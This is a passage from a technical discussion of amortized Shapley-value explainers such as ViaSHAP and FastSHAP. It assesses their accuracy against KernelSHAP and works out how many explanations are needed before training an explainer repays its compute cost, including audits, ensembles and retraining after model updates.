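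Alkhatib and colleagues prove that the best possible network outputs the exact Shapley values of its own predictions. Their proof assumes that the second term reaches zero, which can happen only if the features don't interact. But the conclusion also holds with interactions if the network is flexible enough and its baseline output is zero. Under those conditions, for any fixed set of predictions, the attributions that minimize the second term solve the KernelSHAP regression, so they are the Shapley values. Like FastSHAP's proof, this one doesn't cover a network that doesn't reach the optimum.

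#### How accurate is it?

The main tests used 25 tabular datasets. The strongest version of ViaSHAP is a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which learns one-dimensional curves and combines them. It had the best average rank for predictions among seven methods, but its advantage over two leading tree ensembles, XGBoost and random forests, was not statistically significant. Versions built from small conventional networks predicted less well.

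Alkhatib and colleagues judged the explanations against reference values, which they computed by running KernelSHAP to convergence on the trained ViaSHAP model. They also trained FastSHAP to explain the same model. ViaSHAP had the higher rank correlation with the reference values on 21 of the 25 datasets, and the higher $R^2$ on the same 21. An $R^2$ of 1 means a perfect match, and a negative value means a worse match than giving every feature the same average attribution.

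| Dataset | Features | ViaSHAP, Spearman | FastSHAP, Spearman | ViaSHAP, $R^2$ | FastSHAP, $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 14 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Higgs | 28 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| MC1 | 38 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.88 | −0.02 |
| Jannis | 54 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Indian Pines | 220 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.33 | −0.62 |

As in the FF-SHAP comparison, FastSHAP may have been at a disadvantage if it learned from a surrogate. ViaSHAP also has a more basic advantage, since its training can change the model to fit the attributions, while FastSHAP has to explain a fixed model. ViaSHAP's attributions were still poor on Indian Pines, even though they add up exactly to its prediction.

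On CIFAR-10 images, Alkhatib and colleagues removed the half of each image that an explanation ranked highest. With ResNet18, one of their three networks, the score based on the model's accuracy fell to 0.61 using ViaSHAP's ranking and 0.76 using FastSHAP's. When they kept only that half, the scores were 0.99 and 0.95. ViaSHAP did better on both tests with all three networks, but such tests don't measure how close an explanation is to the Shapley values.

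ViaSHAP performs much worse when hidden features are replaced with values drawn from the data instead of a fixed baseline. On the Adult dataset, $R^2$ fell from 0.95 to −0.78, and the predictions became less accurate. The published method also requires a model trained by gradient descent, which excludes ordinary decision trees.

#### Why it doesn't explain an existing model

ViaSHAP is a new model with its own predictions, so a bank that rejected an applicant using XGBoost can't explain that decision with ViaSHAP. The bank could train ViaSHAP to imitate XGBoost, but the attributions would explain the imitation, which may use the features differently to reach similar predictions.

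The second loss term also changes what the network learns, because it penalizes interactions. Suppose each feature is equally likely to be −1 or 1, the correct output is $x_1x_2 + x_3$, and the prediction loss is squared error. A network that keeps a share $a$ of the product has a prediction loss of $(1-a)^2$ and a second term of at least $a^2/6$. With $\beta = 10$, the default, the total is lowest at $a = 0.375$, so the best network drops more than half of the interaction. The second term didn't noticeably harm predictions in the experiments, where ViaSHAP ranked cases more accurately than the same network without it on 15 of the 25 datasets and less accurately on six. But the two networks could still use the features differently.

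#### What remains opaque

ViaSHAP's final step is a sum that anyone can follow, but a network computes each number in the sum. A feature's attribution can depend on every other feature, so no single curve shows how that feature affects the prediction. ViaSHAP therefore isn't the kind of readable model that Rudin recommends.

Exact Shapley values leave much of a model unexplained too. At (1, 1, 1), the toy model $x_1x_2 + x_3$ and the additive model $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + x_3$ both have Shapley values of (0.5, 0.5, 1). But changing $x_2$ to 0 lowers the toy model's output by 1 and the additive model's by 0.5. Someone who wants to know what would change a decision has to query the model itself, even if the explainer is perfectly accurate and fully understood.

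## How many explanations repay the cost of training?

In calculations from published compute figures, the number of explanations needed before training saves compute overall ranges from about a hundred to more than two hundred thousand. The number is lowest when each call to the explained model is slow and a sampler would need many calls to match the explainer's accuracy.

### The break-even volume

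Someone has to train an explainer before it can explain anything, whereas a sampler can start at once. Let $T$ be the cost of training, $c_s$ the cost of one sampled estimate and $c_a$ the cost of one amortized explanation, all in the same unit, such as seconds or model calls. Explaining $Q$ inputs costs $T + Qc_a$ with the explainer and $Qc_s$ with the sampler. These totals are equal at the break-even volume,

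$$Q^* = \frac{T}{c_s - c_a}.$$

The comparison is fair only if both methods are equally accurate, so $c_s$ should be the least compute that sampling needs to match the explainer's error. Suppose that training the toy explainer takes 40,000 model calls and a forward pass takes almost no compute. The explainer's output, (0.45, 0.55, 1), is as accurate as plain permutation sampling with 400 calls, so the break-even volume is 100 explanations. If the sampler pairs each ordering with its reverse, it needs at most eight calls, and the break-even volume rises to at least 5,000.

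The training cost $T$ should include everything that sampling would not require. Depending on the method, this can include training a surrogate, labeling the training and validation inputs, and any training runs discarded while tuning the network.

### FastSHAP's run times

Jethani and colleagues timed their image experiments on a single Tesla V100 graphics processor. The table gives their results in minutes.

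| | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| Training for FastSHAP | 693.57 | 146.49 |
| Training for KernelSHAP with a surrogate | 362.03 | 73.22 |
| Explaining 1,000 images, FastSHAP | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Explaining 1,000 images, KernelSHAP with hidden pixels set to zero | 453.69 | 1,089.50 |
| Explaining 1,000 images, KernelSHAP with a surrogate | 460.10 | 586.12 |

On CIFAR-10, KernelSHAP without a surrogate takes 0.454 minutes per image, so FastSHAP makes up its 693.57 minutes of training time after about 1,530 images. On Imagenette, it does so after only about 135. Part of the gap arises because CIFAR-10 has about five times as many training images, and training took nearly five times as long.

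The paper describes the training times as the time to train "the surrogate and/or explainer models", which leaves some doubt about what they cover. KernelSHAP has no explainer to train, so its training time must be for the surrogate alone. FastSHAP needs both networks, and its training time is about twice KernelSHAP's on both datasets, which suggests that it includes the surrogate. If it doesn't, adding the surrogate's time raises the break-even volumes to about 2,330 and 200.

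The closest comparison is with KernelSHAP using the same surrogate, because both methods then estimate the same Shapley values. Both also need the surrogate, so training it does not change the break-even number of explanations.

| Alternative to FastSHAP | Does FastSHAP's training time include the surrogate? | Break-even, CIFAR-10 | Break-even, Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, hidden pixels set to zero | Yes | 1,530 | 135 |
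| KernelSHAP, hidden pixels set to zero | No | 2,330 | 200 |
| KernelSHAP, same surrogate | Yes | 720 | 125 |
| KernelSHAP, same surrogate | No | 1,510 | 250 |

None of these figures adjusts for differences in accuracy between the methods. KernelSHAP ran with its default settings, and the researchers compared the methods only with insertion and deletion tests. If KernelSHAP needed four times as many subsets as it used to match FastSHAP's accuracy, the volumes in the last two rows would fall to about a quarter. If it needed only a quarter as many, they would roughly quadruple.

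KernelSHAP's run times also look long for the amount of computation. FastSHAP's explainer is a slightly shortened copy of the classifier's architecture, and one pass through it takes about 2.4 milliseconds. At that speed, KernelSHAP's default 2,440 subsets would take about 6 seconds per image, but it took 27 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 65 on Imagenette. The two classifiers share an architecture and an image size, so this more than twofold difference doesn't come from the model. Software overhead is a likely cause. If a better implementation evaluated each subset in 2.4 milliseconds, the volumes in the first row would rise to about 7,100 and 1,500.

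### Counting model calls

Covert and colleagues avoid most of this problem by counting arithmetic operations instead of minutes. One call to their image classifier takes 17.6 billion operations. One pass through the explainer takes 21.3 billion, because it has extra layers. During training, the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the weights, takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Training on one image once therefore takes about 64 billion operations, the equivalent of 3.65 classifier calls. Fifty passes over the training set take the equivalent of 182.5 calls per image.

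| Cost | Classifier calls |
|---|---|
| Labels for 9,469 training images, 512 calls each | 4.85 million |
| Fifty passes over the training images | 1.73 million |
| Labels for 1,962 validation images, 512 calls each | 1.00 million |
| Total | 7.58 million |

The first two rows add up to 6.58 million calls. This explainer was about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 20,000 subsets, so training it took as many calls as about 330 KernelSHAP estimates of the same accuracy. Including the validation labels, which the training process used to decide when to stop, raises the break-even volume to about 380. For someone who would otherwise use KernelSHAP's default 2,440 subsets, the break-even volume is about 2,700 without the validation labels and 3,100 with them, and the explainer's explanations are more accurate than KernelSHAP's would have been.

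The figure of 380 may be too low for new images, because the match with 20,000 subsets was probably measured on images in the training set. Samplers that need fewer calls would also raise the figure. If the tree-based sampler of Witter and colleagues needed only 3,100 calls to match the explainer, the break-even volume would be about 2,400.

The total also covers only one training run, although Covert and colleagues tuned the learning rate. Each further run of fifty passes adds 1.73 million calls and raises the break-even volume by about 86 explanations. The runs may have been shorter, since the models converged in fewer than 25 passes. The total excludes preparing the classifier for images with missing patches, but KernelSHAP needs the same preparation.

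Fifty passes took about four hours on one consumer graphics card. At that rate, all 7.58 million calls would take about 17.5 hours, and a single estimate with 20,000 subsets would take almost three minutes.

### Explaining a fixed collection

Someone who wanted only 380 explanations could label those 380 images and train on them, instead of labeling more than 11,000 first. Covert and colleagues tested this approach by giving KernelSHAP and amortization the same computation per image. KernelSHAP used 2,440 subsets per image, while amortization used 2,257 per label and the remaining computation for training. The amortized explanations had lower error at every collection size tested, from 250 images to about 10,000.

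Both methods use the same total compute here, so the break-even formula doesn't apply. The training labels are sampled estimates for the same images that need explaining, so they require no extra computation. Training takes 7.5% of the compute budget. Spending that share on more subsets instead would reduce KernelSHAP's squared error by only about 7.5%, so the network only has to improve slightly on its labels to be more accurate than KernelSHAP with the same compute. Amortization can therefore be worthwhile for 250 images, even though the break-even volume for a large explainer is 380.

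The result for small collections is less clear because the budget counts only training images. For 250 images at 2,440 calls each, that budget is 610,000 calls. If that experiment also used labels for all 1,962 validation images, at 2,257 calls each, those labels required another 4.4 million calls, about seven times the stated budget. Covert and colleagues write that amortization still has a significant benefit after counting validation labels, but they don't give a separate result for each collection size. Someone with 250 images could hold back a few dozen for validation, but the signal for when to stop training would be noisier.

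### When the labels cost more than the explanations

Training an explainer for text can take a lot of computing time. Yang and colleagues labelled 25,000 Yelp reviews using 25 orderings each, which took 184 seconds per review on an A100 graphics processor, or about 53 days in total on one processor. The resulting explainer was about as accurate as using three orderings, which takes 22 seconds per review. It would therefore have to explain about 208,000 reviews before the time saved matched the time spent on labelling alone.

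The difference from the image result is easier to see if we leave out the cost of training the network. With $n$ training inputs and a cost of $c_\ell$ per label, the break-even volume is roughly

$$Q^* \approx n\,\frac{c_\ell}{c_s}.$$

An explainer that is more accurate than its labels breaks even at fewer than $n$ explanations, because a sampled estimate of equal accuracy takes more computation than a label. The image labels used 512 calls each, while a sampled estimate needed 20,000 to match the explainer. The Yelp labels used 25 orderings each, but a sampled estimate needed only three to match the explainer, so the Yelp explainer breaks even only after more than eight explanations per labelled review.

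Smaller training sets would lower the break-even volume. Yang and colleagues report good performance with about 5,000 labelled reviews. If an explainer trained on that many were still as accurate as three orderings, it would break even after about 42,000 reviews. Noisier labels could lower the volume further. In principle, a network can learn from single-ordering labels, which take 7 seconds each instead of 184. With 25,000 such labels and no loss of accuracy, the explainer would break even after about 8,300 reviews. Assuming no loss of accuracy is a big assumption, since Yang and colleagues used 25 orderings throughout, but they suggest looking for labels that take less computation.

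Sometimes another group has already computed the labels. For the sentence-pair dataset MNLI, Yang and colleagues took 9,815 explanations from Thermostat, a public collection of precomputed explanations for language models. Computing these at the speed they measured would have taken about 350 hours. Anyone who can download labels for the exact model they want to explain only needs to train the explainer, so the break-even number of explanations is lower.

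### When the explained model is fast

Large image and text models make sampling slow. Many tabular models are much faster, and sampling from them may cost so little that training an explainer isn't worthwhile. Consider a hypothetical model that takes 0.1 milliseconds per call, and suppose that a sampler needs 500 calls to match the explainer. Each sampled estimate takes 50 milliseconds, so one hour of training pays for itself after

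$$\frac{3{,}600\text{ s}}{0.05\text{ s}} = 72{,}000$$

explanations. A sampler that needed only 200 calls, the lowest figure in FastSHAP's tabular tests, would raise this to 180,000. A small network might train in five minutes instead of an hour, which would bring the 72,000 down to 6,000.

With few features, exact calculation may be fast enough to make both methods unnecessary. The twelve census features have 4,096 subsets, which take 0.41 seconds per prediction to evaluate at the same hypothetical speed. Calculating exact Shapley values for 5,000 predictions would take about 34 minutes, which is less than an hour of training.

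Amortization usually saves even less time on tree ensembles, because TreeSHAP needs no sampling. Replacing $c_s$ with TreeSHAP's running time gives the break-even volume. If TreeSHAP took 1 millisecond per prediction and an explainer took 0.1 milliseconds (again hypothetical figures), the explainer would have to produce four million explanations to make up for an hour of training. If TreeSHAP were as fast as the explainer, the training time would never be recovered. The explainer would also be less accurate, because TreeSHAP is exact for its own value function.

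An explainer could still make sense for a tree ensemble if TreeSHAP is too slow, since TreeSHAP's running time for marginal Shapley values grows with the size of the ensemble and the number of background rows. An explainer could also make sense if the user needs the conditional values that a surrogate estimates, which TreeSHAP doesn't compute.

### The cost of keeping it reliable

The basic formula assumes that every explanation takes a single pass and that nobody checks the results. Suppose instead that the user trains $k$ explainers on the same labels and samples again for the inputs with the highest risk of error. They also audit the explainer against reference values. The break-even volume for one version of the explained model becomes

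$$Q^* = \frac{L + kF + A}{c_s - kc_a - (1-\alpha)c_f},$$

where $L$ is the cost of the labels, $F$ the cost of training one network and $A$ the cost of the audits. In the denominator, $\alpha$ is the coverage and $c_f$ is the cost of the extra sampling for each rejected input.

The next table applies this formula to the image explainer, again assuming that KernelSHAP needs 20,000 calls to match it. The ensemble has 20 members, the number that Monteiro Paes and colleagues used to detect bad explanations from text and tabular explainers. The audit uses 100 images and a million calls per image, as in Covert and colleagues' accuracy tests.

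| Set-up | Break-even volume |
|---|---|
| One explainer, no resampling or audit | 380 |
| Resampling the riskiest 20% with 20,000 calls each | 470 |
| Twenty explainers | 2,000 |
| One audit with 100 million calls | 5,400 |
| All three | 8,800 |

The audit adds by far the most to the break-even volume, because it takes about 13 times as much compute as training. A smaller audit would use the two-reference correction for sampling noise. With two estimates per image and about 2,440 calls per estimate, 100 images would take 488,000 calls and add about 24 explanations to the break-even volume. This audit would be less precise, but a user could repeat it every month for years before using as many calls as the million-call references.

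The ensemble takes a lot of compute even though all 20 networks can share the same labels. Each network needs its own training run, and every new input has to go through all 20 to measure their disagreement. The error predictor that Monteiro Paes and colleagues also tested needs only one small network and the existing labels, so it would add much less compute.

Resampling adds little here because the user rejects only one image in five. If the extra sampling takes as much compute as the estimates that the explainer replaces, the break-even volume is roughly the original one divided by the coverage, so 50% coverage doubles it. At the same coverage, extra estimates that take twice as much compute as $c_s$ use up everything the explainer saves, and no number of explanations makes up for the compute used in training. This calculation somewhat understates the benefit of resampling, because resampling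 also makes the explanations more accurate, and a sampler would need more calls to match them.

#### Retraining after an update

Each time the explained model changes, the user may have to retrain the explainer, which then has to reach its break-even volume before the next update. In the tabular example, that volume is 72,000 explanations per model version, or 2,400 a day if the model changes every 30 days and 72,000 a day if it changes daily.

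Starting from the old explainer's weights can shorten training, but the old labels describe the old model. For the image explainer, relabelling all the images would take 5.85 million calls, 77% of the original 7.58 million, even if the network needed no further training. A user could save more calls by relabelling only some of the images, if the update was small enough for the old explainer to remain mostly correct.

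Auditing the old explainer first takes 488,000 calls, about 6% of the compute needed to train a new one from scratch. If the audit shows that the old explainer is still accurate enough, the user can keep it and spread the compute used to train it over the new model's explanations too.

### Paying for speed

Some users have a good reason to train an explainer that will never reach its break-even volume, because they need each explanation quickly. At the run times from the FastSHAP experiments, KernelSHAP would take about 45 minutes to explain 100 CIFAR-10 images, while training FastSHAP would take 11.6 hours, about 15 times as long. Once trained, though, FastSHAP explains an image in 2.4 milliseconds, while KernelSHAP takes 27 seconds. If a customer is waiting at a counter, or a fraud analyst has to decide whether to block a payment, that speed may justify the extra 11 hours of computing.

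This argument is strongest when the inputs arrive unpredictably. If the images are already in a database, the company can run KernelSHAP overnight and store the results, so nobody has to wait. Ten processors could also shorten the wait by running the model calls in roughly a tenth of the time, since the calls don't depend on one another once KernelSHAP has drawn its subsets. The total computation stays the same, but the company has to keep ten processors available for incoming requests.

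Users who don't need accurate Shapley values have faster options that require no training. In Jethani and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, GradCAM took about 23 milliseconds per image, and DeepSHAP, a biased approximation of Shapley values for neural networks, took about a third of a second.

For the hypothetical tabular model, speed is a weak reason to train an explainer. A sampled estimate takes 50 milliseconds, a delay that a person reading the explanation would hardly notice. Speed might matter for an automated system that has to explain thousands of decisions a second, but at 1,000 a second it would pass the break-even point of 72,000 explanations in just over a minute, so the compute saved alone would justify training.

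Some users can also wait much longer than the average response time. With 80% coverage, one user in five still waits for a sampled estimate. The system could show the amortized explanation immediately and replace it when sampling finishes, but some users would then see the stated reasons for a decision change. Model updates create a longer delay, because labeling data and training the image explainer would take about 17.5 hours on one graphics card. Until then, the operator has to rely on sampling, delay the new model, or show explanations that may describe the old one.
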